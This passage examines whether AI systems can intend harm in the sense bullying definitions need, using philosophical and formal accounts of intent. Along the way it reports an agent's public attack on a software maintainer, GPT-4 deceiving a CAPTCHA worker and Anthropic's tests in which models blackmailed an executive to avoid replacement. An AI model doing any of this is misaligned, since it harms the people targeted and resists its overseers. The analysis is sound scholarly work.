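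One experiment they describe concerns wishes as well as tone. Researchers found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model favours a task. In the default assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving up passwords. In the evil persona, it is strongly active for phishing. Preferences therefore seem to change with the persona, which is a reason to attribute a hostile wish to the persona rather than to the underlying model.

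Beckmann and Butlin don't settle whose mind it would be, if anyone's, but they defend three candidates:

- the model as it runs in a single conversation
- the stretch of a conversation in which it keeps one persona
- the persona itself, across every conversation in which the same model adopts it

If the chatbot was kind until the driving test came up, the second option attributes the insult only to what came after the change. The third groups it with insults that the same persona sent to other users. The model's weights alone are a poor candidate because they may produce comfort for one user and abuse for another at the same time.

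It is harder to say which mind MJ Rathbun is, because its operator switched between models from several companies. Beckmann and Butlin hold that a change of model ends one candidate mind and begins another, even in the middle of a conversation. If the operator switched models between the research on Shambaugh and the post, which nobody has shown, then on their view one mind planned the attack and another published it. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways of drawing the boundaries of an AI self, one of which includes the software and situation around the model. That wider boundary suits Rathbun best, because its personality file, notes and accounts lasted throughout.

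### Whether language models have beliefs and goals

The task that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the mistake of assuming otherwise the "redescription fallacy". People often make this mistake when they dismiss the idea that a language model could have intentions by saying that it only predicts the next word.

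Several recent papers conclude that some AI systems have beliefs and desires, at least on common definitions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like and desires as representations of a state to be achieved, and finds good reasons to think that many AI systems have both. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents built on language models, and finds that a wide range of theories support it. One exception is psychofunctionalism, which ties mental states to the internal organisation of human minds and so may exclude machines that are organised differently.

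The best argument on this side is that attributing beliefs to models helps predict their answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 differently worded questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. From some of the answers, they inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. This is strong evidence that capable models have something that works like belief, but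 it is not evidence of hostile desires, because the questions concerned neutral tasks and often gave the model a goal.

The best argument against attributing intentions to these models is that they are too inconsistent to have goals. A small change in wording can produce very different behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have minds like ours in this respect. They suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour. The second reply does little for the woman's case, since the insult did not please her. The first is more promising because there could be a hostile aim in one conversation even if there is none in the next.

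Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that an agent gets its goals from a user's prompt, often keeps no memory between sessions, and responds to many influences with no clear order of priority. The first objection seems the weakest. A debt collector also gets his goal from someone else, but if he decides to threaten the debtor's children, he has chosen that means himself. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an early AI example from a safety test. GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and the worker jokingly asked if it was a robot. The model's written reasoning included "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and it then deceived the worker. People gave it the goal of getting past the puzzle, but their instructions, as described, did not include the deception.

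Williams compared two types of representation in language models with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, the representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* is more sceptical and finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. On the functional accounts, that conclusion now seems too strong for agents that carry out long tasks and recover when a step fails, but it is still a fair description of the evidence about a single insult from a chatbot.

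### Habit and automatism

An intention may not require planning. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that "model-free" reinforcement learning agents, which do not plan, can act intentionally. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. A model-free agent does this without learning how the world works. Once trained, it takes the action that training has made most likely in each situation, much as an experienced driver brakes at a red light intentionally but without deliberating.

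Ashton and Franklin start with a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. A person intends a result if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. In an AI agent, the reward takes the place of wanting, and the training that favoured the action takes the place of belief. They admit that this may stretch the word "belief", since the agent cannot predict what its action will do. They therefore turn to another of Duff's tests, which counts an effect as intended if the agent would consider the action a failure without it. Many trained agents keep an estimate of future reward, and a fall in that estimate could serve as a sign of disappointment.

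Suppose that training rewarded the woman's chatbot for keeping users talking, and that insults did so only because hurt users stayed to argue. The hurt would then be a means to the reward, and Ashton and Franklin count necessary means as intended. If users stayed just as often when an insult amused them, any hurt would be a side effect. Someone would have to examine the training to find out which it was, because the wording of the insult is the same in both cases. Language models also learn a good deal from their training text about how people react to insults, so chatbots do not act purely out of habit.

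Ashton and Franklin place automatism outside the contrast between quick and deliberate thinking. Automatism is a defence for people who acted without awareness, and it has cleared some who did things in their sleep that would otherwise have been crimes. It could perhaps cover everything a trained agent does, if the agent is never aware of what it does, and so might seem to fit a habitual machine better than intention does. Quick, unreflective action, though, is closer to provocation, a defence for someone who momentarily lost control, which can reduce guilt but doesn't remove it.

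That answer works for people but is incomplete for machines. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who allows habits to be intentional only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. The driver did this when learning to drive, but an agent that has never been conscious could not have. The comparison with a sleepwalker is also imperfect, because sleepwalkers do things they might never choose while awake, whereas a trained agent's habits are the only policy it has. The argument from habit is therefore a reasonable case for functional intent, but it does not show that a machine can satisfy a rule that requires awareness.

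### What each account would grant

The accounts differ more about the woman's hurt than about the insult. The table shows what each account requires to attribute the act, the effect or malice to the chatbot.

| Account | Intending the insult | Intending her hurt | Malice | Is consciousness necessary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anscombe | Its reason for the reply involves insulting her | That reason includes hurting her | Her suffering is the last answer to "why?" | Not explicitly, but people must know their own actions without observing them |
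| Davidson | Belief-like and desire-like states caused the insult in the right way | One of those states was a desire for her distress | That desire served no other desire | Not explicitly |
| Bratman | The insult carries out a plan | It tries another way if she isn't hurt | The plan has no aim beyond her suffering | Not explicitly |
| Dennett | Treating it as meaning to insult her predicts its replies well | A goal of hurting her predicts them better than rival explanations | It stays cruel when cruelty gains nothing else | No |
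| Searle | Never, except as an intention borrowed from a person | The same | The same | Yes |
| Role-play | Only the character intends it | Only the character intends it | Only the character has it | Not for the character's fictional intent |
| Trained habit | Training rewarded insults | Insults earned reward by causing hurt | Training rewarded the hurt itself | Ashton and Franklin don't require it, but Schlosser does |

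Malice is the hardest of the three to find in an existing system. Ashton and Franklin think an agent is more likely to cause harm in pursuit of a legitimate goal than to be rewarded by its creator for the harm itself. The evil persona is the nearest candidate, since it appears without anyone asking for cruelty. But the experiments bring out a general taste for domination and villainy, which is different from wanting one particular woman to suffer. Ordinary malice also seems to involve feelings such as hatred or spite. If those feelings are essential to it, a system without feelings could have someone's suffering as its final goal and still not be malicious.

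Of the four philosophers' accounts, only Searle's plainly makes consciousness necessary, because he held that a mental state must be one that could at least in principle become conscious. Anscombe's requirement that people know what they are doing might also make it necessary, depending on whether a machine could have that knowledge without experience. On Dennett's account, the right pattern of behaviour is enough. Someone who accepts his account, unlike someone who accepts Searle's, can therefore attribute an intention to hurt to an AI agent while doubting that the agent feels anything.

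## Testing for intent in an AI system's behaviour

People can't observe someone else's intention directly, so they judge it by what the person does and would do if circumstances changed. Suppose a man rings his former wife every night and says he only wants news of their children. If he keeps calling after she starts sending him a daily message about them, his explanation looks doubtful. Researchers have turned this reasoning into formal definitions for software. The definitions concern functional intent, so a system can meet them whether or not it is aware of anything.

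### Intention as a reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines direct intent by what would make another action just as good for the agent. The agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under the other action would be enough. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. "Good" here means utility, a number for how strongly the agent favours a result, and implies nothing about enjoyment.

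The definition separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, leaving the garage alone would suit him just as well, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

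Ward and colleagues then refine the definition for agents with several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single one of these would be enough to make her give. If she were guaranteed the tax deduction whether or not she gave, she would still give for the other two reasons. The refined definition therefore applies to a set of outcomes. Alice intended all of them if guaranteeing the whole set would make keeping the money just as good as giving it, and guaranteeing only part of the set would not. She did not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because leaving it out of the set makes no difference.

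A last refinement limits intention to cases where the action makes the difference to the outcome. For example, a spy might send false signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. If one signal gets lost, but the submarine's crew picks a direction at random and reaches the mines anyway, the spy wanted that result but did not intentionally cause it.

This refinement corrects a problem in an earlier account, given by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe an agent by its probabilities, its utilities and a causal model, which sets out what affects what. They first work out which things the agent intends to affect, by much the same reasoning as in Alice's case. They then say that the agent intends the result it likes best among those it thinks possible. This gives the right answer for a surgeon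 whose patient dies in a risky operation for lung cancer. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived and preferred survival, so the surgeon did not intend the death.

Ward and colleagues show that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule, which identifies what an agent intends by its best possible outcome, can give the wrong answer. In their example, a recommendation algorithm earns reward when a user keeps watching. It can hold the user's attention with addictive videos, but its best possible outcome is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. The rule implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. Under the newer definition, the algorithm intentionally keeps the user watching when its videos hold the user's attention, but not when the app is still running because the user fell asleep. Ward and colleagues also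 prove that, in general, an agent can intentionally cause only those outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world.

### An invented attack

Suppose an AI agent, like MJ Rathbun, is trying to get a software project to accept its code, and a maintainer has refused. The agent can reply politely or publish an attack on her. It assigns a utility of 1 to acceptance and 0 to rejection. It estimates that an attack has a 0.6 chance of putting the project under public pressure, and that the chance of acceptance is 0.5 with pressure and 0.1 without it. Attacking reduces the agent's utility by 0.05. A polite reply doesn't reduce its utility and creates no pressure.

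The table compares the two actions and then changes one thing at a time about the polite reply.

| Option | Chance of acceptance | Cost | Worth to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Polite reply | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Polite reply, with the pressure an attack would have created | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Polite reply, with the distress an attack would have caused | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
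| The same, if distress is what creates the pressure | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |

The agent attacks because attacking is worth 0.29 to it and staying polite is worth only 0.10. If it could exert the same pressure while staying polite, politeness would be worth 0.34 and it would not attack, so it intended the pressure. The maintainer's distress was a side effect, because politeness would still be worth 0.10 if it caused only that distress, and the agent would still attack. Considering the distress and the pressure together does not make the distress intended, since the pressure alone is enough to make the agent stay polite and the definition excludes any outcome that could be left out.

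The answer changes if her distress creates the pressure. For example, the other maintainers might see how upset she is and want to accept the code to stop the attacks. Guaranteeing her distress would then also guarantee the pressure, so the agent would have intended the distress as a means. Like the boy who frightens classmates to get their lunch money, the agent would meet the intent condition in Olweus's definition of bullying.

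Here too, the agent intentionally causes an outcome only when its action makes the difference. Out of 100 attacks, the agent can expect 34 acceptances. If 10 of those would also have followed a polite reply, the agent intentionally caused only the other 24. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account cannot separate the two groups, because it only identifies acceptance as the best result.

Both accounts depend on how the observer draws the causal model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Someone diverts it onto a side track that loops back to the main track, and hitting a man on the side track stops it. If the model lists the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person who diverted the trolley intended the collision but not the death, since the collision was enough to stop it. If the model contains only the death,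 that person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the simpler model is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

The maintainer's case is open to a similar argument. An observer who wants to clear the agent can draw "she is upset" and "the project gives in" as separate effects of the post, while a critic can draw the first as a cause of the second. The best way to choose between these diagrams is to look at how the agent itself represented the situation, for instance whether its notes treat upsetting her as the step that would make the project give in.

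### Harm that the agent foresaw

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Hal Ashton of University College London drew up a list of what such a definition should do, based mainly on English and American law. Ward and colleagues summarise seven of his requirements, and by their own account they meet six:

- The agent must foresee that its action can cause the outcome.
- The outcome need not be likely. The agent in the example would attack, and would intend the pressure, whenever it put the chance of pressure above 0.125, which is where the expected gain starts to exceed the cost.
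- The agent's own beliefs decide what it foresaw, even if they are wrong.
- Intent does not depend on success.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.
- An agent intends a future result only if it is committed to the future actions that would bring it about. Ward and colleagues cover this by applying their definition to an agent's whole policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation.

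Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intent leaves out side effects that an agent obliquely intends. Ashton (2021) adds them in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, using a probability threshold. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it thinks the chance of that effect is above the threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its aim. The second condition covers a plane owner who plants an unreliable bomb on board to claim the insurance. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But their deaths are practically certain if the plan works, so the owner obliquely intends them.

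Ashton does not set a threshold, but suppose it is 95%. If the agent is 98% sure that its post will distress the maintainer, it obliquely intends her distress, even though the distress does nothing for its goal. If it is only 70% sure overall, it still obliquely intends her distress if it thinks that any public outcry large enough to move the project would almost certainly upset her. If it puts the chance at 70% both overall and given such an outcry, it does not obliquely intend her distress and is at most reckless.

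Oblique intent should be easier to show than direct intent, because an observer needs to know only what the agent believed, not what it wanted. Smolin and Wilder's method of inferring a model's beliefs from its answers is one way to start. A capable language model has learned from many descriptions of people reacting to public attacks, so it can probably predict that a post like Rathbun's might hurt. But a model that predicts distress when asked may not have made that prediction while writing the post.

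Ashton also offers his own definition of direct intent, which would be met far more often. The agent must have had a choice, must be able to observe or infer the result, and must foresee that its action can cause it. It must also have aimed at the result, but the aim can be implicit. An agent has an implicit aim if it could have done something that it foresaw would be less likely to cause the result. Read literally, this definition implies that the agent directly intended the maintainer's distress, because a polite reply was less likely to upset her. It also implies that Bob directly intended to destroy Alice's car.

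Ashton defends this condition as a description of what courts do, since they can't observe what the accused was thinking. Someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires cannot plausibly deny meaning to harm them. The example is convincing because it is hard to think of another reason for the shot, but the agent had an obvious other reason for its post, which was to get its code accepted. In cases like the agent's, the implicit-aim condition removes the distinction between aims and side effects, which a test for bullying in Olweus's sense needs to keep.

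### Changing the situation and watching what happens

We can't read a language model's utilities as easily as the numbers in an invented example, so Ward and colleagues propose a version of their test that uses only behaviour. An observer watches what the agent does, then changes the situation so that a particular outcome is already guaranteed, and watches again. If the agent behaves differently the second time, it intended the outcome. They prove that this version agrees with the original definition if the agent always chooses the best action for its goals, in every altered situation, and departs from its usual behaviour only to gain something. Real systems meet those conditions approximately at best.

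Experiments with a video game called CoinRun show what the method can reveal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran on to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, and getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route to collect them. The goal a developer rewards is therefore weak evidence of the goal a system pursues, which matters when a company says it trained its chatbot to be kind.

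Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The results are mainly of historical interest, because far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4 and the results are single conversations without success rates. In one conversation, a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the behavioural test, this change indicates that the first answer was meant to get the user medical help.

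In another demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but not if the user mentioned an apple. The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys and, once the user had said the word, went back to bananas. An agent would be expected to behave this way if getting the user to say "monkey" were only a means of getting them to say "banana".

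The test seems to give the wrong result in the last demonstration. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user made the same request but added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. GPT-4 behaved differently when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so according to the test, it had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

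Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it never intended to teach anyone about C-4. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the word "C-4" shifted the balance between its training to be helpful and its training to avoid harm. In that case, the test may have been right and the teaching intentional. The first explanation seems more natural, but one pair of conversations can't establish which is correct.

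The same problem would affect a test for harassment. Suppose investigators reran the invented attack and told the agent that the maintainer was already in tears. If the agent then dropped the attack, the result would suggest that it had wanted her in tears, but the news might instead have reminded it that a person was at the other end, and its safety training might have made it stop. The investigators would need a comparison in which they told the agent only that a harsh post could leave her in tears. If it dropped the attack in both versions, the reminder would be the likelier explanation. If it dropped the attack only when told that she was already in tears, that would be good evidence that it had wanted to distress her.

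They would also have to run each version many times, because the replies vary. To investigate a real agent, they would need its exact model, personality file and notes too. These would be hard to reconstruct for an agent that ran on several models, as Rathbun did.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, presents a method for assessing an autonomous agent's intent after the event. The method computes the agent's agency and "intention quotient", and generates alternative versions of what happened to add to the evidence. This suits an investigation, which normally begins with a harm and a log file. But it relies on a mathematical model of the environment, with the possible situations, actions and probabilities. Engineers can build one for a simulated car, though a public quarrel among programmers would be much harder to model.

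### Persistence and a proposed score

An agent that keeps pursuing a goal when things go wrong looks more purposeful than one that gives up or switches to something else. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, tested for this persistence as part of an argument that humans should answer for what their AI agents do. They asked an agent to build a small web service with a login system and sabotaged the task while it worked. Software was missing, the agent lacked permission to open files, network ports were already in use, and settings became corrupted halfway through. They randomly varied the order and severity of these failures over fifty trials.

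The agent did not switch to a different goal in any of the fifty cases. When it gave up, it reported that the environment had made the task impossible rather than substituting an easier one. When a command failed, it hardly ever repeated it but tried another approach, sometimes in a different programming language. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay think this is because small repairs could not work, so the agent had to start again with a new design.

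This is good evidence of functional intent towards the goal in the agent's instructions, although zero out of fifty is compatible with a true drift rate of nearly 6% (at the 95% confidence level). It is much weaker evidence about harassment. An agent that wants its code accepted would persist in the same way whether it was using a maintainer's distress as a means or had never considered it. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to ensure the maintainer would be distressed whatever the agent did, and see whether the agent still attacked.

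Gervais and Nay's other experiment comes closer to testing how an AI system treats another party. Two AI agents, one acting for the buyer and one for the seller, negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions, with broad goals and no script. They reached agreement every time. They also opened with extreme demands and invented budget limits and cost constraints. Nobody had told them to mislead each other, so they chose to do so themselves, as GPT-4 did when it deceived a worker about being a robot. However, bluffing over a price is ordinary in a negotiation, and the target was another program.

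Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran both experiments and first evaluated the results, with little human steering. Gervais and Nay see this as a further sign of how independently AI systems now act. But because an AI system helped decide whether AI systems had behaved purposefully, the findings would be more convincing if a repeat with independent scoring reproduced them.

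Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose turning such signs into a score. Their Functional Intentionality Test has five parts:

- purpose, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- foresight of consequences
- volition, or starting things without a prompt
- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions
- coherence between means and ends

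An evaluator gives each part between 0 and 4 points, and the average places the system at one of five levels. An average of 3.0 reaches the second-highest level and 3.6 the highest. The score is meant to help a company decide how much supervision a system needs. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that an imaginary assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3.0, and suggest that a lawyer should approve its important clauses.

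They describe the test as an unvalidated proposal. It does not yet have fixed tasks, researchers have not shown that different evaluators would give the same scores, and a system could behave one way in the test and another way in use. The average can also hide a complete lack of foresight. A system with 0 points for foresight and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level, yet Ashton agrees with Ward and colleagues that an agent cannot intend a result it did not foresee. Even a validated score would describe only how purposeful a system generally is, so it could not establish whether the system meant to hurt a particular person.

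### Simulated blackmail

Some disturbing results come from tests in which a model can get its way by threatening someone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a large set of these tests in 2025. In the best-known scenario, a model works as an agent at a fictional company that plans to replace it, and discovers that an executive is having an affair. It can accept being replaced or use the affair to try to stop the replacement. Claude sent the executive a message threatening to tell his wife and superiors. In an earlier version that Willison quotes, the target was an engineer, and Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

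Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in scenarios that included blackmail and corporate espionage. Models from every developer did something harmful in at least some cases. The news article *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek's R1. The rates changed when Anthropic changed the details of the experiment, so each figure applies to a particular scenario and does not measure the model's general tendency to blackmail.

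Blackmail resembles the version of the invented attack in which distress creates the pressure. A threat to reveal an affair works only if the executive fears exposure. If he were already frightened enough to cancel the replacement, the model would not need to send the message. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a model that sends it to avoid replacement therefore intends his fear as a means, which is direct intent without malice. In the attack on Shambaugh, however, the agent could have been trying to win over other maintainers, whether or not Shambaugh minded.

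The models' written reasoning supports this interpretation. Anthropic reports that the models acknowledged the ethical objections and went ahead anyway. In a passage reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), it attributes the harmful acts to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. A model's reasoning is not a perfect record of why it acts, but reasoning written before an act is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because it can affect what the model does next.

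The main objection, which the researchers raised themselves, is that the test was unrealistic. According to Fortune (2025), they said they had deliberately limited the options and "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". A real agent could usually argue its case, ask another manager or find some other way out. Anthropic added that the results did not represent how people typically used these models, and that it knew of no such case outside a test. It said this before the attack on Shambaugh the following February.

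This objection is a strong reason not to use the 96% figure to predict how often deployed models will threaten people, but it is a weaker reason not to find intent. A clerk who blackmails his manager because it is the only way to keep his job still does so on purpose. His limited options explain why he did it, but he could have accepted losing the job.

A more serious difficulty for attribution is that the scenario resembles the plot of a thriller. The affair and the planned replacement appear together, which makes a threat the obvious next scene. On the role-play view, the model may have been supplying that scene, in which case the intention to frighten belonged to a character. A model might also behave differently if it detected that the set-up was a test. Experimenters could reduce both problems by hiding the affair among many irrelevant secrets and giving the model several ways to object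 to the replacement. If the model still chose the threat, it would be much harder to explain its behaviour as following a plot.

The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had stopped blackmailing anyone in the original test, after Anthropic changed their training data and methods. Teaching a model principles together with examples of good behaviour worked better than examples alone. The company still treats the wider problem as unsolved, with reason. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. None of the four mainly involves threatening a person, so they don't show whether the improved models would also refrain from threats in a scenario their training did not anticipate.

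## Repetition and power when the sender is an AI system

Clear evidence that an AI system aimed to distress someone would meet only one of Olweus's conditions for bullying, which also include repeated acts and a victim who has difficulty defending themselves. With an AI system, observers have to ask whether repeated acts came from the same sender, a question that rarely arises with a human bully. This is because a message can come from one of many simultaneous conversations, from a model that millions of people use, or from an agent that changes models overnight.

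### Why definitions require repetition

Olweus included repetition to exclude trivial incidents, but the criterion is crude. District 65, an American school district, warns adults in its *bully safety tip line* not to wait for a pattern before stepping in, because waiting may be dangerous. According to *Understanding and defining bullying*, researchers have no generally accepted number of acts at which bullying begins. *How do we identify potential perpetrators of indirect bullying* reports that most researchers would count a single act as bullying if it is very harmful or highly likely to recur.

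Repetition also tends to show purpose, add to the harm and make the target fear the next act. A boy may trip a classmate once by accident, but if he does it every day for a week he probably means to, because a series of unrelated accidents is unlikely. Smith, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A thematic analysis of adolescents' perceptions of cyberbullying and cyberaggression*, note that researchers infer intent online from persistence in much the same way.

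Repetition is weaker evidence of intent when the sender is an AI system, because its messages are related. In a chatbot conversation, each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so one hostile reply can make another more likely. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which models that had slipped into an "evil" persona during a conversation were difficult to steer back. Ten insults in a row may therefore show only that the conversation went wrong once, unless the chatbot also changes its approach when an insult fails to hurt.

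The harm of repeated abuse accumulates whoever the sender is. Students in the focus groups for *Beyond the Surface* described acts that were not especially serious but became hard to endure because they happened every day. In *AI can be cyberbullying perpetrators*, Pei, Wang and Chua showed 363 people two abusive messages, one written by a human and one by a language model, without revealing which was which. Participants rated the AI messages as at least as harmful as the human ones and could barely tell them apart. They only imagined coming across the messages on social media, and each judged a single pair, so the experiment did not measure the effect of weeks of abuse.

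A target can also fear the next act when the sender is an AI system. *Bullying as a Developmental Precursor to Sexual and Dating Violence Across Adolescence* includes such fear in its criterion for bullying, "repetition or fear of repetition". A human bully who promises to stop will remember the promise, but a chatbot's promise has an effect only while it remains in the text the model reads, and a new conversation may begin without it. The company can change the chatbot for everyone at once, as Luka did when it restricted Replika's sexual features. A frightened user therefore has more reason to trust a change to the product than a promise from the chatbot.

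### One post, many views

Researchers on cyberbullying had to rethink repetition before chatbots were common, because a single post can reach a whole school. *Divergent Perceptual Processes on Cyberbullying Between Victims and Aggressors* reports that some researchers require a continuing stream of threats or insults, while others argue that a single post that spreads uncontrollably can hurt the victim repeatedly, much as continued abuse would. The psychologist Catherine Bradshaw, quoted by the University of Virginia, similarly argues that one incident can reach so many audiences that it almost creates its own repetition. *Cyber-bullying among university students* adds that people can store a post and look at it later, and that it is often hard to delete.

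The University of Winchester has the broadest rule. Its guidance states that posting online "itself constitutes repetition", because people can view and forward the content repeatedly. Almost anything posted online then counts as repeated, so the repetition requirement no longer separates a campaign from one rude comment. The UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying has a narrower rule, under which a single harmful post can be bullying if others are highly likely to repost or share it. This rule is better because it depends on something the person posting could have foreseen.

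Even so, the repetition in these cases lies in the exposure, and sometimes in other people's decisions to share. The harm can grow and the target can dread the next viewing, but a post's popularity is not evidence that its author persisted. Some pupils in *How Italian Middle School Adolescents Conceptualize and Navigate Cyberbullying* held that a single act can do enough harm to count as cyberbullying. Researchers' definitions vary too. Smith and colleagues cite a review of 43 definitions of cyberbullying published between 2000 and 2024, in which repetition and power imbalance appeared much less consistently than intent and harm.

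### Who does the repeating

At least four things could count as the single actor behind several AI messages: one conversation, the trained model, a persona that persists through memory files, and the operator or company.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that no lasting party is present when a chatbot insults someone, even within a single conversation, which is the obvious place to look for one. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) reports his point that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each handle one step of the same conversation. In his view, only the written record connects the steps, and the companion who seems to be there throughout is an illusion. If he is right, nothing in the machine has insulted the user twice, even after ten insults, because each insult comes from a different brief event.

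Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps share more than a transcript. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results and uses them to produce later words. In one study they describe, Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". The line ended with "rabbit", and a representation of that word was active before Claude began writing the line. If the same model continues on another server, it normally rebuilds almost identical intermediate results from the transcript.

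They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, an openly available model, after a conversation had led it to behave as if it were conscious. Asked "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. The researchers then altered the stored results for its earlier replies without changing the words of the conversation, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. The experiment is preliminary, but it suggests that a persona passes from earlier replies to later ones, which gives some support to treating ten insults in one conversation as the work of one actor.

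The same trained model produces messages for many users and lasts longer than any conversation with them. But the philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies the party people talk to as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the trained model as that party, partly because it does not change as a conversation goes on and behaves very differently in different contexts. He also allows a conversation to keep one identity when a different model takes over.

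Beckmann and Butlin disagree about such a switch because the new model cannot use the old one's stored results and has to process the transcript from the start. If the switch came halfway through the rhyme, the new model might choose "habit" instead of "rabbit". A hostile plan could be lost in the same way if it existed only in the stored results, but the next model could still read a plan that the agent had written down.

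Keeling and Street go further than Chalmers in separating the character from the machinery. They compare a chatbot conversation to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which two players sustain the characters of a Ruthless Queen and a bard by anticipating each other's moves. The queen has no mind, because the players' minds explain the game more simply. But they argue that in a chatbot conversation, attributing beliefs and desires to the character may predict the exchange better than describing the machinery would. If so, on Dennett's view of the mind, the character really has those beliefs and desires, and it can persist while several models take turns producing its words. They present this as plausible rather than proven.

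MJ Rathbun, which kept one personality file while its operator switched models, shows how much these candidates can differ. The copy of the file that Shambaugh published describes the agent as waking up "fresh" in each session and its files as "how you persist". Suppose an agent like this insults a maintainer on Monday using one company's model and again on Tuesday, in a new session, using another's. Two actors sent one insult each if the actor is the conversation or the model, but one actor sent both if it is the persona. The operator sent neither insult but kept the agent running on both days.

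The persona is the most convincing choice of sender if Tuesday's insult draws on Monday's, for example because the agent's notes name the maintainer and list what to try next. If the notes describe only a combative personality and don't mention her, the two sessions are more like insults from two people with similar temperaments.

AI agents are even harder to count when they can copy themselves. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask whether that is one agent or many. They propose grouping AI systems by the goals they share. To explain why, they describe twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law must treat them as two agents. But if each twin is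 content as long as either gets what she wants, the law should treat them as one.

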